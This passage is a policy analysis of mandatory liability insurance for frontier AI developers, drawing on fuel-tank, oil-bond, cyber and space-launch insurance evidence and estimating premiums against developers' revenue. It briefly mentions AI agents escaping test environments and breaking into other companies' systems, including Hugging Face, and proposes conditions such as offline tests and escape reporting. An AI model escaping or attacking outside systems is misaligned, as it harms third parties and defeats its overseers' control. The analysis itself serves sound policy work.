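The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers do much of a regulator's work and are sometimes better placed to do it than government. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of their paper, explains that regulating behaviour requires information that is costly to acquire, and that government agencies have no particular advantage in acquiring it. Insurers already collect and sort such information to set their prices. A review of the paper on the legal website Jotwell adds that insurers, unlike agencies, face competition, which gives them a motive to reduce risk.

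Trout summarises Ben-Shahar and Logue's reasons why an insurer would want its customers to have fewer accidents. Once it has sold a policy, preventing accidents reduces the claims it has to pay. Lower risk also lets it charge lower premiums and win customers from its competitors, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, however, Avraham and Porat (2023) see a risk that insurers will act to maintain or even increase dangers that create demand for their policies. They discuss insurance that pays ransoms for kidnapped travellers. Some commentators believe it encourages kidnapping, because kidnappers expect to be able to collect, and more kidnapping then increases demand for the insurance. An insurer of AI developers would probably have less to gain from increasing danger, since one catastrophe could cost it far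 more than years of extra premiums.

The most prominent sceptics are Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors. Trout credits them with collecting cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, charged too little to gain customers, or helped companies avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. They also argue that a deductible should not count as a way insurers improve safety, because it only means that the firm has bought less insurance. The example supports them, because the deductible only brought back a security programme that the firm would have run if it had never bought a policy.

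Trout tries to work out when each side is right. In his framework, insurance can make a firm safer than it would be uninsured only if something was already distorting the firm's decisions, such as being judgment-proof, and the insurer corrects more of that distortion than it adds through moral hazard. In the example, an insurer that can observe the $200 million precaution but not the security programme reduces expected harm from the large accident by $500 million a year and increases expected harm from the smaller one by $250 million, a net reduction of $250 million. If the insurer can observe neither, expected harm rises by $250 million. Trout does not try to measure the two effects in any real industry, so his framework can help identify where insurance might make firms safer, but not by how much.

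He expects insurers to improve safety least where a firm's own customers suffer the harm, because those customers already demand safety, as in Weil's toaster example. Insurers have the most potential to improve safety where rare, very costly accidents hurt outsiders, such as when a model escapes during testing and attacks other companies' computers. Nobody outside the developer has much influence over those tests unless the law provides it.

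Insurers may also pay for safety measures that benefit many firms at once. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next to it. The owner has no reason to consider the benefit to neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street does. AI safety research is similar, because competitors can often use what one developer discovers. Insurers can organise research more easily than millions of homeowners can, but this advantage is smaller in frontier AI, where there are few enough developers that they could organise it themselves if they were willing to cooperate.

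### What happened when Michigan's petrol stations bought private insurance

Moral hazard is hard to measure because careless firms may also be keener to buy insurance. Trout cites two studies of motorists that give some idea of how much it matters. The first, published in 2004, found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers became insured. The second, a later one, looked at drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer once monitored.

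The best evidence on companies comes from insurance for leaks from underground fuel tanks in the United States. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required petrol stations and other tank owners to show they can pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of cover per incident. Many small stations protested that they could not afford insurance, so states set up funds to cover them. Owners typically paid about $100 per tank each year, however old or badly protected the tank was, and a tax on fuel supplied most of the money.

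By the mid-1990s the state funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this difference to test whether prices that reflect risk lead to fewer leaks. They followed sites with about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003 in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which also kept its state fund.

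Private insurers charged much more for tanks that were likely to leak. One large insurer's base premium ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The insurer also added 10–20% after a leak. Some insurers refused to cover the worst sites.

These prices made it worthwhile to replace old tanks sooner. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks at a site would reduce the premium by about $3,300 a year. Yin and colleagues estimate that doing so a year early would cost the owner roughly $2,700, mainly in interest. A Michigan owner would therefore gain about $600, while an Illinois owner would lose the full $2,700 because the state fund charged the same for old and new tanks.

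| State | Insurance from mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close their old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, that meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks and a saving of about $400 million, at an average clean-up cost of $125,000.

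Half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open. The number of tanks over 20 years old at these sites did not change in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. The other half came from sites that closed. Roughly the same share of sites closed in both states, but those that closed in Michigan had been leakier.

Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that Michigan's owners simply hid more leaks to avoid higher premiums, because failing to report a suspected leak carried a penalty of $11,000 a day, inspectors visited regularly, and buyers normally tested the soil before buying a site. But they had no direct measure of unreported leaks.

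A more serious limitation is that only one state changed its system. Michigan had older tanks and more leaks at the start, so it had more room to improve. The study's margins of error allow for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for any other differences between Michigan and its neighbours. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the test in the nine states that had since closed their own funds.

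The study also compares two kinds of insurance and includes no uninsured firms. It is good evidence that risk-based pricing reduces the moral hazard of flat-rate cover, but it cannot show that insured stations were safer than they would have been without insurance, which is what Abraham and Schwarcz doubt. For a legislature that has already decided to make developers prove they can pay, though, the relevant choice is between flat and risk-based prices. The result counts against a government AI fund that charges every developer the same fee.

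The tank funds also show how hard it is for a public insurer to be strict. States could refuse to pay for leaks at sites that broke the technical rules, but an Environmental Protection Agency official told the researchers that they did not always do so. Owners and legislators had come to see payment as an entitlement, and refusing it would have left polluted sites uncleaned. After an AI catastrophe, a government fund would face the same pressure to pay, however reckless the developer had been.

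*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) adds that fines and safety rules may work less well for tanks, because a small station can escape a large fine by going bankrupt and firms may ignore a rule requiring good risk management.

### Why cyber insurance achieved less

Fuel tanks are unusually easy to insure well. Corrosion causes most serious leaks, an insurer can check a tank's age and material from its paperwork, and new double-walled tanks are known to be safer. Leaks are also common enough for insurers to learn from them. Cyber insurers have none of these advantages, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that they have done little to make their customers more secure.

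Cyber insurers at first lacked data on attacks. American companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. The insurers' own claims records also went out of date quickly. When ransomware claims surged around 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also found it hard to judge a company's security. Most relied on long questionnaires, which can show that a company uses encryption but often not whether it is set up properly. More thorough inspections might have annoyed customers, who could move to a less demanding insurer. Premiums therefore depended mostly on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent money on better security often paid no less for its insurance, like the firm in the example whose insurer cannot see the precaution.

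Insurers also did not know which safeguards to demand. They could have learned from their own claims, but the lawyers they hired to oversee investigations sometimes did not want a record of which protections had been missing, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the report. Trout accepts that this has happened, and adds that some of these lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that had been attacked.

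Such behaviour is rational for an insurer, because it pays only for harm that leads to a successful claim. If victims of the $100 billion accident had a 50% chance of winning in court, the insurer's expected payout on its $50 billion policy would be $250 million a year. The $200 million precaution would halve this payout by making the accident less likely. Lawyers who reduced the victims' chance of winning to 25% would also halve it, probably for much less money, but without preventing any harm.

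Trout favours strict liability for AI catastrophes partly because it would leave less to dispute in court. He also wants laws that require companies to disclose their safeguards and incidents, because disclosure makes it harder to hide evidence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on advice prepared for California, objects to the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. If the law does not hold a developer liable for some kind of harm, its insurer will never have to pay for that harm and has no reason to price it.

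Trout thinks cyber insurers have recently improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, helped by cloud companies that already hold much of the information. Insurers have also agreed on safeguards that every customer should have, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a user to confirm a login with something besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making it standard. Insurers probably helped, but companies were also suffering more attacks in those years, which gave them their own reason to adopt it. Neither side of this argument has evidence as clear as the comparison between Michigan and Illinois.

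### Boilers, light bulbs and factories

Supporters of insurance often cite older technologies. Weil credits insurers with building the inspection systems behind boiler safety and with backing Underwriters Laboratories when electricity was new and dangerous. Trout adds workers' compensation. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. He also cites car insurers, who paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags during a century in which deaths per mile driven fell by 90%.

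These cases show that insurers sometimes act as safety regulators, but they are weak evidence of how much insurers improved safety. Factories, cars and boilers all became safer over the same decades for other reasons, including better engineering and new laws. In the factories, the liability rule and the insurance arrived together, so it is unclear which caused the fall in injuries. Weil gives no accident figures for boilers or electrical goods. Weil and Trout also both argue for AI insurance, and chose cases that seemed to have gone well.

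As with fuel tanks, inspectors in these cases can examine physical equipment that stays much the same from year to year. They can compare a boiler, a lamp or a machine guard with a known standard and order the owner to fix it. Nuclear insurers also inspect the plants they cover, which change slowly.

### Would insurance make AI developers more careful?

*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, expects insurance to create moral hazard among AI developers. An insured developer might test its models less thoroughly or spend less on systems that detect misbehaviour. The memo says developers might also prefer safeguards that are easy to show an insurer over ones that reduce the danger, release more autonomous models sooner, and take longer to withdraw a faulty model after an incident. A developer could even advertise its insurance as proof that it was safe when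 the insurer had barely checked.

Moral hazard matters more for accidents costing a few billion dollars, which the richest developers could pay for themselves, than for the largest catastrophes, which no developer could pay for. A law could reduce it by requiring a large deductible, perhaps several billion dollars for a company with Anthropic's resources and less for a start-up.

Whether insurers would do enough good to outweigh this harm depends first on how much effort they make. Trout finds that insurers watch large business customers more closely than small ones, and that they work hardest when a single claim could be enormous, because waiting to learn from past claims would be too risky. Their effort would also depend on the policy limit. In the running example, the $200 million precaution cuts the insurer's expected claims on a $50 billion policy by $250 million a year, which would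 pay for a large team of specialists to check the precaution. On a $50 million policy, like the largest that AIUC sells, it cuts them by only $250,000 a year. That might pay for one specialist, so the insurer would probably send a questionnaire instead.

An insurer of frontier AI developers would have few customers. With only five, for example, it could study each closely but would see too few accidents to learn which safeguards work. Losing even one would also cost it a large part of its income. Cyber insurers avoided intrusive inspections for fear of losing business, and an AI insurer would have more reason to do so, unless developers couldn't get insurance elsewhere. This is part of the appeal of a mutual, which Trout argues would be independent enough to be strict because no single developer would control its board. Still, its members would share an interest in low premiums and few restrictions,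 and the mutual could lose no more than its policy limits in a disaster.

**Expertise.** Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers have the staff to examine complex AI systems, and there is little agreement on which safeguards an insurer should require. Trout replies that AI systems are in one way easier to examine than nuclear plants, because an insurer can cheaply hire people to attack a working model. Such tests would probably reveal weak safeguards against ordinary misuse, but they may reveal less about how a model would behave with more autonomy than the testers gave it. The insurer would also need access to the company to see how it supervises its AI agents internally.

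AI models change quickly, so a safeguard that works on one model may fail on its successor, after the insurer has already given the discount. An insurer could instead set conditions that still apply when the model changes. For example, it could require that test environments have no internet connection, that someone outside the development team can halt a test, and that the developer reports every escape within a day.

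An $80 billion reserve was not enough to make the firm take the precaution when doing so also delayed a new model and lost the firm $1 billion in business. Insurance would do no better, because even if it covered the entire $100 billion, the precaution would lower the fair premium by only $500 million. Skipping the precaution is bad for society, because most of the business lost to a delay would go to rival developers, and customers would still be served.

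Insurers can influence developers more here by refusing cover than by changing its price. If a developer needs insurance to keep its licence and its insurer insists on the precaution, the developer must comply or stop. The delay would also hurt each developer less if the others had to take the same precaution. But competing insurers would be reluctant to impose it first, and none of them could impose it on a developer in a country that doesn't require insurance. A mutual, or a single pool of insurers, could more easily apply one rule to every licensed developer.

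### What a crude premium can still do

Trout's point that even a crude premium can slow expansion also holds in the running example. Suppose the firm plans to release a new agent that would earn $60 million a year and raise the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points. The expected harm to society is $200 million a year. An uninsured firm would release the agent, because it would count only the extra risk to its own $10 billion, an expected cost of $20 million a year. With a $50 billion policy, the firm's premium would rise by $100 million a year, so it would not release the agent. The insurer would need to know roughly how dangerous such agents are on average, but nothing about the firm's safeguards.

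But a careful firm would pay the same. If its safeguards kept the extra chance of an accident to 0.05 percentage points, the expected harm would be $50 million and the agent would be worth releasing. A $100 million premium increase would still stop the release. Crude pricing would therefore keep some useful products off the market.

An insurer that based premiums on revenue or number of customers would charge nothing extra for dangerous work inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test and served no customers. To reflect such risks in its premiums, the insurer would also have to count test runs and internal use of agents, and only the developer could supply those figures.

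### Could private oversight displace public regulation?

Trout believes insurers could take over much of the regulation of frontier AI. If legislators agreed, they might see less need to set up a public regulator, and if insurers then failed to do the job, legislators might not find out for years.

A 2022 law will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber attacks to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff think Congress could have introduced this requirement twenty years earlier if officials had not assumed that the private sector, led by insurers, would collect the data. It is hard to be sure, since companies that disliked reporting their failures would probably have opposed the law anyway. Whatever its cause, the delay left both insurers and the government without good figures on which attacks were common or which defences worked.

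Insurers may also withdraw coverage instead of regulating. CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator of AI use in the United States in practice, but criticizes insurers for excluding AI risks when they could have set standards for covering them. A blanket exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike. A rich company then has to bear its own losses, which may make it more careful, but a judgment-proof company still has as little to lose as before.

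Insurers could also lobby for stricter AI laws, as car insurers did for airbags. But they would have much less reason to support rules against disasters whose losses exceed their policy limits.

Schwarcz and Wolff would start with compulsory reporting of AI risks and incidents, and they praise California's SB 53 for choosing this over liability. Trout also welcomes the law's disclosure duties but wants clearer liability too. Reporting is unlikely to displace oversight by insurers or by a public regulator, because insurers need the data to set prices and the regulator needs it to check whether insurers are doing their job. If Congress required developers to carry insurance, it could also require insurers to hand over their inspection reports and claims records, so that a regulator would already have information to work from if the market failed.

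## Do minimum sums discipline risk-taking, or do they only screen out small firms?

A high policy limit gives an insurer good reason to inspect a developer, but makes the policy harder for a small company to afford. A minimum sum can therefore make an industry safer by giving firms more to lose, so that they take more care, or by excluding firms that would have taken too little. Both effects seem to have occurred, mostly among small firms, when Texas required its oil producers to post bonds. In frontier AI, a sum that insurers might realistically cover would change little for the largest developers and could be more than a start-up earns.

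### Capital screens by wealth, insurance by price

Shavell's 2005 paper compares a minimum asset requirement with compulsory liability insurance. In his model, people decide whether to engage in a risky activity and how much care to take. The government can see what they own, but not how much they gain from the activity or how careful they are.

In Shavell's model, an asset requirement makes nobody more careful. People who own enough carry on as before, and everyone else has to stop. This can still help, because those with the fewest assets take the least care and are the most likely to do work that isn't worth its risk. But it also stops some people whose work is worthwhile. Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the harm an accident would cause, because someone who could pay for almost all of that harm already behaves almost ideally, and excluding them prevents very little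 damage.

Compulsory insurance works differently, as one of his examples shows (restated here in millions of dollars). An accident would cause $100 million in harm and has a 10% chance of happening regardless of precautions, so the expected harm is $10 million. Two-thirds of operators would gain $5 million from the activity and should stay out. The other third would gain $15 million and should go ahead. Without a rule, an operator with less than $50 million in assets expects to lose less than $5 million, so it takes part even if it would gain only $5 million.

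A $50 million asset requirement keeps out the low-gain operators, because those with enough assets to qualify would not profit from taking part. But it also excludes every high-gain operator with less than $50 million. If the law instead required enough insurance to cover the whole accident, each operator would bear the full $10 million in premiums and expected losses. The low-gain operators would drop out, and a high-gain operator would need only $10 million of assets to take part.

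Insurance does better here even though the insurer knows nothing about how careful each operator is. If the insurer can observe care, premiums also make the remaining operators more careful, and Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement then beats the best asset requirement. If it can't, either may be better, because insurance weakens the incentive to take care, partly by charging a premium that leaves the buyer with less to lose. In another of his examples, an operator with $50 million can spend $2.49 million to cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 15% to 10%. With $50 million at stake, an uninsured operator saves an expected $2.5 million, so the precaution is just worthwhile. After paying even $1 million for insurance, the operator has $49 million at stake, the expected saving falls to $2.45 million, and the precaution costs more than it saves.

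Firms, unlike individuals, can borrow against future profits, so a firm whose work is worth its risk should be able to finance its insurance premium. Shavell concludes that full compulsory insurance is desirable for firms if insurers can observe how much care the firms take. This holds only if the premium is close to the expected loss and investors can recognise worthwhile work. He makes an exception for accidents that harm only a firm's own customers.

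Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, change one assumption, so that care reduces the size of an accident instead of its probability. They show that it could then be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity completely. The running example helps to explain why. The firm has $10 billion, so it would lose everything whether its accident cost $100 billion or $50 billion, and has no financial reason to limit the damage. For an AI developer, limiting damage includes releasing a model in stages and being able to shut down its agents quickly.

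### What happened when Texas made oil producers post bonds

Oil and gas wells can contaminate groundwater, and somebody has to plug them when they stop producing. A small operator could once escape much of the cost by going bankrupt. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all operators to have a bond or similar cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the law to study how bankruptcy protection affects an industry.

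The requirement applied to each operator from its first annual licence renewal after February 2002. The state regulator assigns the renewal months, and operators cannot change them. Boomhower could therefore compare operators that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one. Most operators were tiny, with four in five earning less than about $1 million a year.

The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* estimates how many of the operators already producing before 1997 left the industry each year, with years running from March to February.

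| Size of operator | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, when the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% |

In Boomhower's main estimates, the exit rate rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, or roughly 300 to 400 more departures than usual among some 6,100 operators. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison gives 7.5 points, so a national slump in the oil industry is an unlikely explanation. From 2003 the exit rate was below its pre-law level, which suggests that some operators who left in 2002 would have left within a few years anyway.

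The smallest 80% of operators cut their output by about 5% once they needed a bond. Many also transferred leases, the rights to produce at a site. Among the smallest 60% of operators, 15.6% of leases were transferred that year, compared with 9.0% in the years before and after. For their best leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Most of the production they gave up therefore continued under larger firms, which had better environmental records. Boomhower also found a fall in high-cost production, and this production may have done more harm than good.

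The environmental improvement was large. Departing operators had been leaving about 16 "orphan" wells a month, which nobody was left to plug, and after the change they left about three. Violations of water-protection rules per lease fell by about a quarter, and by a third among the smallest 80% of operators. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs, or by 51% using Louisiana as a comparison. But Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so it is unclear which of them became safer.

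*Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, says that violations fell partly because practices improved. Many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left. Insurers considered a driller's safety record when they set its premium, so drillers that wanted to stay had a reason to improve.

The summary doesn't divide the gain between these causes, but a rough calculation suggests that departures alone are unlikely to explain it. Averaged over the four smaller groups in the table, an extra 8% or so of operators left in 2002 compared with 2001. If those extra operators had run 8% of small operators' leases, they would have had to commit about 38% of the violations for their departure to cut the rate by a third. That could be true if the worst operators committed far more violations than the rest, but it is more likely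 that some of those who stayed also became more careful.

The drop in orphan wells is harder to interpret. Before the law, departing operators abandoned about 0.08 wells for each lease they had run, compared with about 0.025 afterwards. Those who left after the law acted more responsibly, but the most reckless operators may have left in the first year because they couldn't get a bond, so that later departures came from a more careful group.

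Some good operators may also have closed. In 2003, Texas legislators considered a bill to relax the bonding requirement. According to the Texas House Research Organization, its supporters argued that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price in the market after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If they were right, some producers closed because bonds were scarce that year and not because their wells were dangerous, and AI insurance is even scarcer than those bonds were.

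### Moving the danger to another company

Large firms can also pass hazardous assets to small ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells often change owners. Wells that earn little are particularly likely to do so, and especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. Wells that changed owners produced similar amounts in later years but were less likely to be plugged. The data come from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

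Some of these sales may simply transfer old wells to companies that can run them more cheaply. But if the required bond is smaller than the cost of plugging a well, a rich company also gains by selling the well to one that can go bankrupt. An AI developer could similarly move its riskiest training runs into a thinly funded affiliate, or license a model to one. An insurance duty that applied only to large companies would encourage this.

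### How far the Texas result applies to AI

Boomhower concludes that financial assurance is an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries, according to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. In one respect, his study is better evidence for AI than the evidence from Michigan fuel tanks. Some of the Texas operators had no bond before the law, so the study tests the introduction of a requirement, not only a change in how insurers price risk.

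But part of the benefit in Texas came from moving production to larger firms that were already safer. Nobody has shown that larger AI developers are safer than smaller ones. The best-known break-ins of 2026 involved agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This may be partly because the largest companies run the most capable agents and are better at detecting what went wrong. Still, if a start-up closed and its customers moved to OpenAI, there would be no strong reason to expect less harm.

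Texas also had thousands of producers left after the weakest closed, and their oil was much the same. Losing one of five frontier developers would affect prices and the range of approaches to building AI far more.

### What a $2 billion policy would cost

Trout recommends a $2 billion minimum, which would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year at his estimated price of 6–10% of the limit. That rate is hypothetical, because it comes from estimates for policies of a few hundred million dollars and insurers do not offer AI developers $2 billion in coverage. The shortage of insurers might push the price higher, though a mutual might charge less.

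The table compares this premium with developers' revenue. The 2025 figures are Trout's, and the last row is Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill includes the $500 million threshold.

| Developer | Revenue a year | Premium as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 2025 | About $30 million | 400–667% |
| Cohere, 2025 | About $100 million | 120–200% |
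| A developer just at the threshold | $500 million | 24–40% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About $2 billion | 6–10% |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | About $67 billion | 0.2–0.3% |

The same policy would be a trivial expense for Anthropic, but Cohere could not pay for it out of its revenue. Anthropic's burden would have fallen by a factor of more than 30 in under two years, however, so a successful start-up might need help with the premium only for a short time.

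Measuring the premium against revenue also overstates the burden on companies funded mainly by investors. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly 150% of its revenue. The premium would have added at most 4% to that spending. For a developer spending $1 billion a year, it would add 12–20%. A company that cannot raise another $200 million probably cannot afford to train a leading model either, so computing costs would usually exclude it before insurance did. Insurance would be the larger obstacle for a company that had found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, but that company would also be a good candidate for compulsory cover.

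### Whose incentives would change?

Suppose a start-up with $300 million in assets and a developer with more than $100 billion each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $2 billion accident. Each could halve that chance by taking a precaution. The table shows how much each would save per year by doing so, assuming the insurance policy covers the whole accident and the insurer passes on the reduction in expected claims.

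| Developer | No insurance | Insured, and the insurer can see the precaution | Insured, but the insurer cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $1.5 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Large developer | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |

The policy could greatly improve the start-up's incentives. The large developer already stands to lose the full $2 billion, so insurance could only weaken its financial incentive to prevent such an accident. An insurer might still make the developer safer by insisting on precautions that overconfident managers had neglected, but the improvement would come from inspection, not from the minimum sum.

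If the insurer can't observe how careful the start-up is, the start-up also takes less care to avoid accidents larger than its policy limit, because a $160 million premium would leave it with only $140 million in assets to lose. The premium would still act as an entry fee, discouraging the start-up from operating unless its work was worth $160 million a year.

### Which developers can already pay?

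Trout concluded from his $20 billion test that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem, although he had expected it to be and had previously argued so with Weil. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, so $20 billion of insurance would barely change what they had at stake, but it could make a large difference for smaller developers.

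Trout thought xAI was financially safer than its $100 million of annualised revenue suggested, because it controlled a supercomputer with 200,000 Nvidia chips and had the backing of Elon Musk, whose fortune was then about $374 billion. Trout valued the chips at roughly $4 billion but wasn't sure that xAI owned them. Limited liability would normally protect Musk from having to pay xAI's victims, so the company could be judgment-proof despite his wealth.

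Anthropic's ability to pay has changed the most clearly. In 2025 it would probably have needed new investment to pay $20 billion, but thezvi calculates that it now has $131 billion, which would cover that amount. OpenAI was also growing very quickly when Trout wrote, so it has probably become better able to pay too. Trout predicted that the start-ups would end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, and Anthropic's growth fits that prediction.

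Mistral and Cohere would have to be far larger to pass the same test. A $20 billion requirement would therefore mainly constrain companies that could not meet it alone and barely affect those that could. Anthropic could pay for a $100 billion accident only by using most of its cash, and several companies that pass the $20 billion test might be unable to cover the larger loss. A minimum sum high enough to discipline the largest companies would far exceed what insurers could supply and would exclude nearly everyone else.

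### How captives favour large developers

A rich developer could avoid much of the cost of a mandate by insuring itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns. Any premium not needed for claims would stay in the group. A start-up would pay the same premium to an outside insurer and not get most of it back, so the mandate would cost it far more.

Self-insurance does not weaken a developer's incentive to avoid accidents it can afford, because it still pays for them. Shavell notes that most of the laws he examined let firms count their own assets towards the required sum. In his model, a firm rich enough to do this never buys insurance. Requiring it to buy insurance would make sense only for other reasons, such as having an outsider inspect its work or ensuring that the money is still there after an accident. Those reasons are strong in frontier AI. They support limits on captive insurers,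 and such limits would also reduce the largest developers' cost advantage.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

A developer may earn little from a model whose weights it publishes, because anyone can run the model without paying. The benefits go to users, researchers and other companies. Shavell's argument that a worthwhile firm can borrow to pay its premium fails here, because the developer can't borrow against benefits that other people receive. An insurance requirement could therefore prevent a release that would do far more good than harm.

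Open-weight models are hard to insure because nobody can monitor or withdraw them after release, so requiring insurance could prevent some releases. For a weak model, the lost benefits probably matter more than the risk avoided. But if a model could help someone attack a power grid, it is reasonable to ask the developer to find somebody willing to bear the risk before releasing it. Universities and non-profit laboratories might need a sponsor to pay for cover, but the sponsor would have a reason to ask what the model could do.

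A licence condition would have less influence over developers abroad. A government could demand proof of cover from a foreign company that sells access to its model in the country, but it would struggle to demand this from one that has no local office and publishes its weights online. If the requirement drove a domestic start-up out of business, some of its customers might switch to an uninsured foreign model. The danger would remain, and victims would find it even harder to obtain compensation.

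### Is excluding a start-up a cost or the purpose?

In his 2024 paper, Trout accepts that liability would create barriers to entry, but argues that the industry will produce natural monopolies anyway, where one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. This is a weak reason to disregard the barriers. If the market is already likely to concentrate, a law that speeds this up could leave customers with fewer choices sooner. The remaining developers might also become so important that no government would let one shut down because an insurer refused to cover it.

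A mutual insurer could add to the incumbents' advantage. Trout suggests a mutual partly because developers would own it, which would prevent a monopoly insurer from overcharging them. But that protects only the members. If a newcomer needed the mutual's cover to get a licence, its future competitors would decide whether to admit it and how much to charge. They could reject it as too dangerous when their real worry was that it would undercut their prices, and outsiders might find it hard to tell.

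The safety case for excluding thinly funded entrants is still serious. Trout points out that start-ups often have to grow quickly or close, so falling behind a competitor can seem more urgent than a rare catastrophe. A founder whose company will run out of money next year has little to lose by taking a risk that might bankrupt it. Fewer developers could also race less intensely and agree on precautions more easily, though the largest companies are racing too and have far more computing power.

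Whether a start-up should be excluded depends on how much harm it would add. Suppose its work is worth $100 million a year to society and it has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident. Expected harm is $20 million a year, so the start-up should operate. If an insurer charged it $160 million a year, mostly to cover capital and uncertainty, it would close and society would lose $80 million a year. If the chance of an accident were 8%, expected harm would be $160 million and the same premium would rightly keep the start-up out. Insurers can't yet reliably tell which of these two risks a start-up poses.

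Losses above the policy limit could reverse the first result. If the start-up also had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, its expected harm would rise by $1 billion a year, and it should not operate even if its insurance were free. A company training a more capable model than anyone else might add that much danger, however small its staff and revenue, but a company copying models that others released two years ago is unlikely to. Exclusion is easiest to defend for the first kind of company, but a requirement based on a fixed sum would treat the many start-ups for which it is hardest to defend in the same way.

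## How would a regulator set the sum and enforce the condition?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, sets a separate insurance requirement for each launch. It estimates how much harm the rocket could do to outsiders, and the launch company must show before the launch that it can pay that sum. A regulator of frontier AI could copy much of this procedure but would struggle to make the estimate it depends on.

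### How the FAA sets the sum for a launch

Congress created the requirement in 1988, partly because treaties make a country liable for damage from the objects it launches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

The sum required for a space launch depends on the "maximum probable loss". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines this as the greatest loss from injury and property damage that anyone could reasonably expect from the launch. A loss counts if its probability is at least one in ten million for harm to outsiders, or one in 100,000 for harm to government property and staff.

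Suppose the FAA simulated 100 million launches and ranked them by the harm they did. The tenth worst would mark the one-in-ten-million level. If it killed or seriously injured 33 people and damaged no property, the maximum probable loss would be $99 million, at the $3 million per casualty that the FAA has used since 1986. Actual requirements are often around $100 million, according to the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by advisers drawn largely from the space and insurance industries.

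The company must then insure itself for the maximum probable loss, up to $500 million or the most cover available worldwide at a reasonable cost, whichever is lower. If claims exceed the required sum, the government may pay up to a further $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989. It can do so only if Congress provides the money, according to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*. The U.S. Code rules out payment for harm caused by the company's wilful misconduct. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* explains that the company is again responsible for claims above the government's share.

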